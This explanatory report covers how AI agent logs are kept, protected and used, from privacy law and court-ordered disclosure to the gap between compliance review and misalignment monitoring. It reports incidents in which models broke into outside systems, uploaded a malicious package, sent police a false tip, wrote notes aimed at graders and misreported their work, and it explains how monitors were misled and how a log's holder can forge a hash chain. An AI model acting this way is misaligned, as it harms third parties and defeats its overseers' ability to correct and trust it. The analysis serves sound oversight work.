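Record-keeping and data protection duties conflict less than they first appear to, because a duty to keep a specific document usually prevails over a request to erase it. General duties such as Article 12 of the EU AI Act are harder to reconcile with data protection, because a firm that doesn't know exactly what it must keep can't easily show that it kept no more than necessary. Caution might lead a compliance officer to store everything and a data protection officer to store very little, and both could defend their choice.

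### How the brokerage could satisfy both

The brokerage could split the log into parts and treat each differently. In this example, the three-year retention period for the email comes from Rule 17a-4, and the other periods are invented.

| Part of the record | Example | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Agent opened file 4471 at 10:02:24 for the adviser | Three years | Compliance staff |
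| Messages sent to clients | The email | Three years | Compliance staff |
| Contents of files the agent read | The brother's balance | 90 days, or until a dispute ends | An investigator, with a second person's approval |
| Passwords | A database login in a command | Removed before storage | Nobody |

Tamper-evident storage complicates the deletions, because removing the brother's balance after 90 days would break a hash chain. The brokerage can avoid this by storing the balance elsewhere and putting only its digital fingerprint in the chain. When it deletes the balance, the fingerprint remains and the chain still verifies. But because the number of plausible balances is limited, someone could compute the fingerprint of each until one matched. To prevent this, the brokerage should append a long random number to the balance before taking the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the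 balance.

Products don't always allow such fine distinctions. Anthropic explains in its course for administrators that an Enterprise customer sets one retention period for the whole organisation. The shortest is 30 days. The activity feed, which lists events such as sign-ins, lasts six years whatever the customer chooses. With a single period, the brokerage would have to set 90 days for everything and copy its clients' emails to its own archive before Anthropic deleted them.

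Several problems would remain. If the brother complained in the fifth month, the brokerage could prove that the agent had opened his file, but no longer what it had read there. The brokerage might be unable to say whether the balance came from his account or from the trust. Metadata can also be sensitive by itself, as the divorce folder shows. Lawyers could argue over whether a fingerprint linked to the brother is still his personal data. He also can't ask for anything unless he knows about the log. The GDPR generally requires a firm to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, but a line in a privacy notice is unlikely to make him think of his sister's email.

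### Monitoring the adviser

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council elected by the staff must agree before an employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" broadly, so the law covers any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Telemetry that attaches an email address to every approval almost certainly qualifies. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

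In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, partly because OpenAI could see what they typed but the employer could not. The arrangement needed no agreement with the works council, but it left the company with no log of that use. If the company had bought a business plan with central transcripts, the works council would have had a much stronger case.

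An employer and its works council can agree in advance what a log may be used for. The Frankfurt office might promise never to use approval times to assess individual advisers, and to let a member of the works council attend when an investigator opens a transcript. Such promises fit the GDPR's rule on purposes well and help keep the log usable as evidence. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to consider evidence from software that recorded every keystroke on an employee's work computer, because the employer had used it without a concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. An agent's transcript is less intrusive, since it covers only work given to the agent, but if an employer searched one for a reason to dismiss somebody, a court could refuse to consider that evidence too.

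American employers have much more freedom. Federal law generally lets them monitor their own systems, and some states only require notice. Since 2022, for example, New York has required private employers that monitor email and internet use to tell new staff in writing.

The EU AI Act treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If the Frankfurt office fed its agent logs into an AI system that scored its advisers, that second system would be subject to its own logging requirements from December 2027.

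### How strangers' chats became evidence

A court can take control of a firm's logs away from it even if the firm has kept its promises about them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

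The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats users had deleted. OpenAI did not say it would. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to preserve all output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

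The order covered ChatGPT users on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that used OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order did not affect Enterprise and education customers or API customers with such an agreement. The delete button stopped working as expected for users who had not paid for these stronger privacy terms.

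OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein refused in June and found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving the output of accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named. OpenAI would therefore have to keep a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in July 2025, but could normally erase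 one from Berlin.

### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read some of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that they asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says it has complied.

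The judges accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but thought it was sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the data. Stein also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps, because users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI objected that almost none of this material mattered to the case. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) states that the plaintiffs conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. The judges replied that chats that looked irrelevant could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI's later arguments support the judges on this point. In October 2026 it told the court that its expert had found only 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the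 news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Calculating that rate, about one in 830,000, requires counting the chats without reproductions too. A court that wants to know how often a system does something therefore needs records of ordinary use, which belong to people with no part in the dispute.

Deleting logs also carries legal risk. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", in the words of a lawyer quoted in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). A company that keeps deleting logs under its published policy after a lawsuit begins may have to defend that policy in court.

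The same could happen with agents. If the client's brother later divorced, his wife's lawyer might seek the brokerage's log because it mentions an account he had not disclosed. A log made to supervise software could then affect how the couple's money is divided. Removing personal details would be harder than with chats, since an agent's log contains folder paths, file contents and account numbers that together identify people. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises firms to specify in their contracts what a vendor keeps, for how long, and what it will do if a court asks for it.

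### Records that banks had to keep

OpenAI stored chats for its own reasons, but Congress required American banks to store records of their customers' payments. The courts have had fifty years to work out the consequences of that requirement.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to keep copies of customers' cheques and to report large cash transactions. Congress wanted the records for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. Banks, customers and a civil liberties group challenged the law. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping rules, reasoning that a bank that keeps a copy has not yet given it to anyone. Officials would still need a subpoena or other legal process to see it. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the government seizes a cheque when it forces a bank to copy it.

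The 1974 decision had relied on legal process to protect customers, but in *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Court held that a customer could not use the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, to contest that process. Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey distillery and not paying the tax. They subpoenaed two banks, which supplied copies of his cheques and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective. The Court ruled that he had no Fourth Amendment right to object, because the records belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily shared the information with them.

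Congress restored some privacy protection with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify a bank's customer and allow time to object before obtaining the customer's records. The Act has exceptions, including one for grand juries.

The Court limited *Miller* in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone companies without a warrant, and the Court held by five votes to four that they had needed one. It reasoned that location records were far more revealing than cheques, and that Carpenter had not really chosen to share them, because a phone produces them whenever it is switched on. The majority left *Miller* in place for ordinary bank records.

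An agent's log resembles both kinds of record. The adviser chose to give the agent a task, as Miller chose to write his cheques. But she didn't choose each file it opened, and a year of transcripts could describe her working life almost as closely as location data describes a person's movements. The brother has a better argument for privacy than either Miller or the adviser, since he shared his balance with the brokerage and nothing with the model company. Courts could reasonably treat his information differently from hers, even though both are in the same log.

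*Carpenter* would not have helped ChatGPT's users in any case, because it restrains the government and the news organisations were private parties in a civil lawsuit. Stein's remark about voluntary disclosure follows much the same reasoning as *Miller*, but the Fourth Amendment does not directly apply in such lawsuits, where judges weigh privacy against relevance.

### What "zero data retention" means

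A customer can limit demands for stored data with a zero data retention agreement, since the model company then has no saved prompts or answers to hand over. The company still sees each prompt while generating the answer and can run automatic safety checks on it.

Zero data retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and may keep data longer if the law requires it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. The agreement also doesn't bind other companies, so an outside service may keep the requests an agent sends it. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, a guide for Claude Code, warns that a programmer who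 signs in with a personal account isn't covered by the employer's agreement.

Many features that make agents useful require storing data, so these agreements don't cover them. The table combines information from Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Your data*.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to a model | Eligible | Eligible |
| Agent sessions on the company's service | Not eligible; transcripts last until deleted | Not eligible; stored data lasts until deleted |
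| Uploaded files | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Large batches of queries | Not eligible; kept 29 days | Not eligible |
| Running code on the company's servers | Not eligible; kept up to 30 days | Temporary files go when the container expires |
| Most capable models | 30-day retention by default | Eligible, but OpenAI can withdraw this from particular customers |

A brokerage that wants zero retention without building its own agent loop can use the self-hosted version of Anthropic's Managed Agents, which leaves the transcripts with the customer. Anthropic's Compliance API does not capture sessions on users' computers when zero retention applies to them, so the firm cannot get a transcript of those sessions from Anthropic, but it also avoids the risk that somebody else will demand one.

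Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for the most capable models in June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5 and a related model. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the reason is that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each exchange immediately can't connect them. For example, a hacker with a stolen password might ask for one harmless-looking piece of an attack at a time.

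Regulated firms objected to the retention requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default in December 2026, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the result. However, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for patterns in that data and sends any warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the contents. OpenAI has developed a similar system, which sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem.

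Other customers can choose task by task. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes how a firm with zero retention can accept 30-day retention for one workspace and leave the others unchanged. The brokerage might use Fable 5.2 in that workspace for market research and keep clients' files in another with an older model.

In these systems, privacy concerns move records away from where it is convenient to keep them. The model company first received a copy of everything to meet the demand for safety monitoring. Because the banks objected, that copy is now moving to accounts the customers control. The model has stayed on hosted servers throughout.

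### Are logs safer in one place?

The case for hosted custody is strongest when the alternative is a log on every laptop. If twenty advisers each carried clients' financial details on a laptop, a thief would need to steal only one. If the brother asked for his data to be erased, the brokerage would have to search every machine and its backups. A hosted service can delete data on schedule and record who looked at what. Few small brokerages could, with their own staff, match the controls Anthropic describes for the data it retains for safety monitoring. Anthropic says that each time its staff access this data, the access is recorded in a log they cannot suppress or change, and that the data is deleted automatically after 30 days unless it is flagged or the law requires keeping it.

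But scattered records do protect people from having their conversations collected in bulk. The news organisations could obtain 20 million conversations with a single order because one company held them all. If the same chats had existed only on users' computers, no lawyer could have collected a comparable sample. A central store also gives a hacker far more to steal, as Microsoft's customers discovered.

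As a middle option, the brokerage could collect its laptops' logs on its own server, with restricted access and automatic deletion, and anyone who wanted them would have to go to the brokerage. Hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator might eventually offer similar protection on a rented server. For a firm with someone competent to run it, a store it controls seems the better choice for clients' files. A five-person brokerage with no security staff is more likely to lose a laptop than to have its model company receive a sweeping court order, so its clients are probably safer with the hosted log and a short retention period.

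## Do compliance records reveal misaligned behaviour?

A short retention period protects people whose data is logged, but it limits how far back anyone can search for behaviour that rule-makers did not anticipate. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during a test in January. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have had no transcripts of that test to search.

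So far the brokerage has used its log for *compliance monitoring*, which means keeping and checking records to show that people and software followed legal or company rules. Safety researchers do *misalignment monitoring*, which means looking for aims or methods that nobody intended. A transcript can serve both purposes, but a firm can do compliance monitoring very well and still learn almost nothing about misalignment.

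### Two ways to read a log

| | Compliance monitoring | Misalignment monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent keep a stated rule? | Did it do what its users meant, by means they would accept? |
| Data | Actions, approvals, times and identities | The same, plus file contents, the agent's reasoning and its final report, preferably from many runs |
| Timing | Often months or years afterwards | During the run or soon after, and again when researchers learn what to look for |
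| Reader | Compliance officer, auditor, regulator or court | Safety researcher, usually with an AI model to do most of the reading |
| Cost of a miss | A fine, a lost dispute or a customer without compensation | Anything from one wrong answer to a fault that recurs at every firm using the model |

A compliance officer checks the log fields that show whether a rule was followed, while a safety researcher often starts with odd behaviour. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. No rule forbade these notes, but they suggested that the model had learned to write for whoever was grading it. The company undid three days of training, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

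A court can usually wait for a log, but an agent that has left its test environment may do more damage every hour. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which monitoring software took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the run three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop it.

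### A run that keeps every rule

Suppose the brokerage corrects its permission settings after the brother's complaint. A month later another client asks whether he could own a similar fund more cheaply, and the adviser tells the agent to compare his fund with the ten closest alternatives. The agent opens the client's file and the fact sheets of three funds. It then drafts an email stating that it compared all ten and that his fund is the cheapest. The adviser finds the draft clear and sensible and approves it.

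The client has received a false statement about his money, but the compliance program finds no violation. It checks the same three rules as before, and the agent requested no trade, paid no refund and opened no other client's file. The log could also score perfectly on all five of Nian and colleagues' conditions. It covers every step and names the adviser, and nobody has altered it.

The log would show that the agent opened only three fact sheets, which cannot support a claim about ten. A monitor would find the problem by comparing the agent's report with its tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues did in their tests. If the agent opens all ten fact sheets, finds a cheaper fund and leaves it out of the report, the monitor would have to read the fact sheets too. If the agent instead picks a measure of cost that happens to favour the client's fund, each step may be defensible. Someone might need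 the agent's reasoning, or hundreds of similar runs, to tell whether the choice was reasonable or the agent habitually reaches the answer that causes the least trouble.

None of these versions requires the agent to have a secret plan. It may just have learned that confident, complete-looking answers earn approval. But Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that pursued their own motives against a user's instructions, including by altering records and mislabelling a transcript.

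The brokerage could respond by adding a fourth rule that an agent's report may not claim more work than its tool calls show. A program could check the simplest version of this rule, and misreporting would become a compliance matter. Many safety findings can become rules this way, but only after somebody notices the behaviour.

Compliance records can also provide the first sign of misaligned behaviour. When the brokerage's original agent tried to sell a fund, the permission check blocked the sale and the log recorded the attempt. One blocked order is little evidence of misalignment, but if the agent responded to refusals by trying the same sale through other tools, a researcher would want to see every attempt, including those that a compliance officer had closed as successfully prevented.

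### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, invent and carry out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy anything, give personal details or send anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false lead in a murder case is arguably destructive, but a program checking for logins, purchases and personal data would have found nothing wrong.

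Both organisations had evidence of the tip. Anthropic could later quote its wording, and the police found the submission in their website's records, where the site had marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known to look until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

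The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

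A rule against working around restrictions would cover many of these cases, but it would be hard to apply automatically. An agent that tries a second website after the first fails is usually doing its job. Whether the second attempt works around a restriction depends on why the first one failed and what the agent understood about the failure.

### Transcripts that nobody had examined

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, in its largest search of its records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported.

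The search was quick and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR. The transcripts contained the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken one person more than 750 years of full-time work at ten minutes per transcript. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

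Stored transcripts made all of this possible, including a discovery that came seven months late, but storing them had not led anyone to examine them. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests as they happened but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of those runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been 47%. A 1% sample can help a compliance team find frequent problems, such as advisers often forgetting to record approvals, but it would probably miss a problem this rare. Gans and Holden's model shows that reviewing more runs also has limits if agents can hide evidence.

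### The same transcript, two verdicts

Even after finding the incidents, Anthropic at first misjudged them, describing them in July as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had been told they had no internet access, an outside partner's test environment had given them access by mistake, and they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September, after a fuller study, Anthropic had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued their task.

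The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to find a hidden piece of data in a security exercise. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. It kept attacking in most versions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

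A compliance reviewer would have had trouble reaching any verdict, even with a record of every command, because the instructions set no rule about scope. They falsely stated that the models had no internet access, instead of prohibiting them from using it, and did not specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to list the permitted targets and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which would give a later auditor rules to check the record against.

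Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

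This case shows that a monitor can give an agent's explanation too much weight, but it doesn't overturn OpenAI's experimental finding that reasoning text generally helps monitors. A firm with only the actions and tool results might have judged this question better than one with the full reasoning. Models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring, so a clean transcript from a monitored run is only partial evidence of how a model behaves when unmonitored.

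### When a setting turns off the log

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that some safety filters had not run for eleven months on platforms it uses to collect human feedback (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The filters, which were meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, were off from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Claude through these platforms, and the unfiltered conversations came to about 133 million exchanges.

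A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of suspicious traffic, so nothing reached the reviewers. They could not have told from the lack of alarms whether nothing had happened or the alarms had stopped working.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message from a person. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety-test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

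These filters looked for dangerous requests from people, so the episode is not evidence about misaligned agents, but the same design fault could affect any monitoring system. A firm should be able to turn off a block without losing the record of what the block would have caught. It could also send a harmless test case through each route every week and check that an alarm arrives. For Anthropic, the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about.

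In April 2026 a tip from an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. Contractors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### What an expert can see in a log

Passi and Singh found in their fieldwork that a person who reads the whole log may still lack the knowledge to judge it. In one task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to label whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of a walk, by combining leg positions with a second file showing when the fly was walking. Some programming tools number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by a frame.

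The code still runs without an error in that case, and the graph looks plausible. A full log would include the mistake, but it would look like any other step. The lead scientist relied on simpler checks, such as plotting the left and right legs to confirm that they alternated, as they do in a walking fly. Such a plot would make some errors obvious, but a one-frame shift could go unnoticed.

Passi and Singh consider auditing after a run necessary, since that is how the scientists discovered that one fly had stood in for the whole group. But they found the records too long, scattered and hard to interpret for most users. Even with everything logged, users often couldn't tell why an agent had chosen a tool or relaxed a constraint. An audit also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. Their findings come from a small number of tasks in a scientific setting, where the staff had unusually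 clear standards for a good method.

They recommend showing users a few cues that matter for the task instead of a scrolling record of everything. At the brokerage, the approval screen could show "fact sheets opened: 3 of 10" beside the draft email. The adviser would probably catch the false claim in seconds without reading a transcript. Someone who knows the work needs to choose the right cue, and that person is more likely to be at the brokerage than at the model company.

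People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes treated automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. Passi and Singh write that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

### Gaps at the model companies

In March 2026, OpenAI described a much more systematic approach, in which an AI monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking examined 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents. The monitor received everything an agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

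The monitor found agents working around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet and attempting prompt injection on their users. OpenAI had found no case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The agents mostly seemed too eager to finish their tasks. The monitor also caught everything that employees had reported independently, but this was a fairly easy test because employees would miss well-hidden faults. A model may also be too lenient with a copy of itself. OpenAI checks runs several times with different monitors, including older models, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

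Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local set-ups. The gap in OpenAI's oversight of agents may have been larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR put coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic on 21 July, when OpenAI was expanding the system. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's is for coding agents and METR's is for agents more generally.

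Other companies had gaps too. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. METR did not report finding such a group.

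In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

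All of these companies control the model and employ many of its users, and several can read its full reasoning. A brokerage has none of those advantages. If these companies could lose track of some of their own agents, a customer shouldn't assume that a hosted service has examined the customer's runs just because it stored them. Much of the published evidence also concerns the companies' own staff and tests. For example, the detailed account of monitoring in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers internal use, which leaves open how closely anyone checks customers' agents for misalignment.

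### Does misalignment monitoring need hosting more?

The argument for having the model company host the agent is that misalignment monitoring needs more data, faster reactions and more expertise than compliance monitoring, and the company can supply all three. The company's advantage is greatest in catching rare faults. hugobowne notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* that Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview flagged clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses.

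If the brokerage's agent were dishonest at that rate, the firm could expect about one dishonest response a year among 480,000 (12,000 runs with 40 model responses each), and its staff might never see a second example. A model company with a thousand such customers could expect about 960 cases a year and might find a common cause. The real rate could be very different for financial work, and Anthropic's figure counts only what its monitor flagged.

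Finding common faults doesn't require that scale. More than half of Smyth and colleagues' test runs ended in a report that hid or omitted unread files. If the brokerage's agent did this anywhere near as often, the compliance officer could discover the problem by comparing thirty reports with their tool calls.

The model company also gets most of its advantage from serving the model, and it keeps that advantage when the loop runs elsewhere. The table compares three of the arrangements the brokerage could choose.

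| What a monitor may need | Agent hosted by the model company | Laptop with a remote model | Downloadable model on the firm's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | Model company; the firm can fetch them | Model company and the laptop | The firm |
| Full reasoning text | Model company, if it keeps it | Model company, if it keeps it | The firm |
| The model's internal activity | Model company | Model company | The firm, with specialist help |
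| Comparison with other customers | Model company | Model company | Nobody |
| Power to block an action | Model company | The firm's loop, or the model company's filters | The firm |

The hosted agent and the one on the laptop differ mainly in who can block an action. But Anthropic found that the automatic checks in products such as Claude Code, which can run on a user's computer, would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. A local agent can therefore have live monitoring, provided the user cannot turn it off.

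OpenAI's monitor covered nearly all coding traffic, even though staff also use Codex on their own computers. The small share it missed came mostly from custom or local set-ups, which gives some support to the idea that coverage depends on where an agent is hosted. But the likelier cause is that some set-ups don't send their activity to the monitor. A company could have the same problem with an unusual agent on a rented server, and could solve it on laptops by requiring a standard configuration.

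Outsiders have also found misalignment. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported the results of testing Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute needed a demanding test and people willing to examine the runs, but it did not need Anthropic to find the behaviour. Independent reviewers matter because a model company may prefer a flattering explanation of its own model's conduct.

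Misalignment monitoring therefore depends much more on the model company than compliance monitoring does, but only slightly more on hosted execution. Wherever the agent runs, the brokerage can use its own log to check whether the agent followed its rules. To learn why the agent keeps misreporting its comparisons, the brokerage may need the model company to examine the agent's reasoning and look for the same fault at other firms. Rein adds that, in every arrangement, people should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical security system.

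## Can an agent run locally and still leave a record others can trust?

Protecting a log is hardest when the agent runs on a machine controlled by its user or the user's employer. Suppose the brokerage runs its agent on the adviser's laptop and, after the complaint, gives the client's brother a log of the run, which he must decide whether to believe. Techniques for protecting the log differ mainly in whom they guard against. Some stop the agent or the adviser from changing it, while others also guard against the brokerage, which the brother has the most reason to doubt.

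### A collector outside the agent's reach

The simplest option is the separate log server discussed earlier, which the brokerage controls and the agent cannot edit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test of this separation. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the agent's own loop. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the loop exposed all 28.

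A firm can build such a collector with free OpenTelemetry software and someone to maintain it. The compliance officer then has good evidence that neither the agent nor the adviser changed an entry after it arrived. But the collector can store only what the laptop sends. An adviser with administrator rights could switch off the telemetry, run a task and switch it on again. The firm might notice if it compared the collector's entries with the model company's usage figures and found, for example, that the company had billed for 240 queries on a day when the collector received 200.

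The brother gains little from any of this, because the brokerage can edit its own server.

### Chaining the entries together

The hash chains mentioned earlier follow a simple formula:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

`h_i` is the new fingerprint, `h_(i-1)` is the one before it, and `e_i` is the event. `H` is the hash function, which turns text into a fingerprint, and `||` joins two pieces of text end to end. Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, but to keep the arithmetic simple, `H` here is the remainder after dividing by 97, and the chain starts at 00. The agent reads the client's file (number 4470), reads her brother's (4471), and refunds $60 (0060). Joining 00 and 4470 gives 004470, which leaves a remainder of 8, written 08. Joining 08 and 4471 gives 084471, which leaves 81.

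After the complaint, someone changes 4471 to 4470, so that the agent seems to have read only the client's file.

| Event | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Entry after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4470 | 08 | 4470 | 08 |
| 2 | 4471 | 81 | 4470 | 80 |
| 3 | 0060 | 13 | 0060 | 04 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 80 for the second event, finds 81 in the log, and catches the edit. Replacing the 81 with 80 only moves the mismatch to the third event. In the toy version, a forger could look for another file number that still gives 81, such as 4568. SHA-256 fingerprints are so long that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

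But whoever holds the whole log can replace both later fingerprints with 80 and 04, and the forged chain will pass verification. Only an outsider who had kept the original final value, 13, would notice the forgery.

*halo-record*, a free Python package for recording agents, builds its chain with SHA-256 in much this way. Its documentation goes too far in claiming that a chain kept by its own operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. The table shows that the holder could edit the log and rebuild the chain, and a reader asked what prevented this when the developer announced the package in brian_kuan's *Show HN*, a forum thread. The documentation for *hark*, an open-source program that runs and records agents on Linux, is more accurate: "An operator-signed hash chain proves nothing against the operator."

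The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone else to keep, whom halo-record's documentation calls a witness. The witness receives only the fingerprint and the number of entries so far. That number shows an auditor where in the log the fingerprint belongs. Sending both every hour would take about 350 kilobytes a year. The brokerage could send them to its accountant, who would learn nothing about any client from them.

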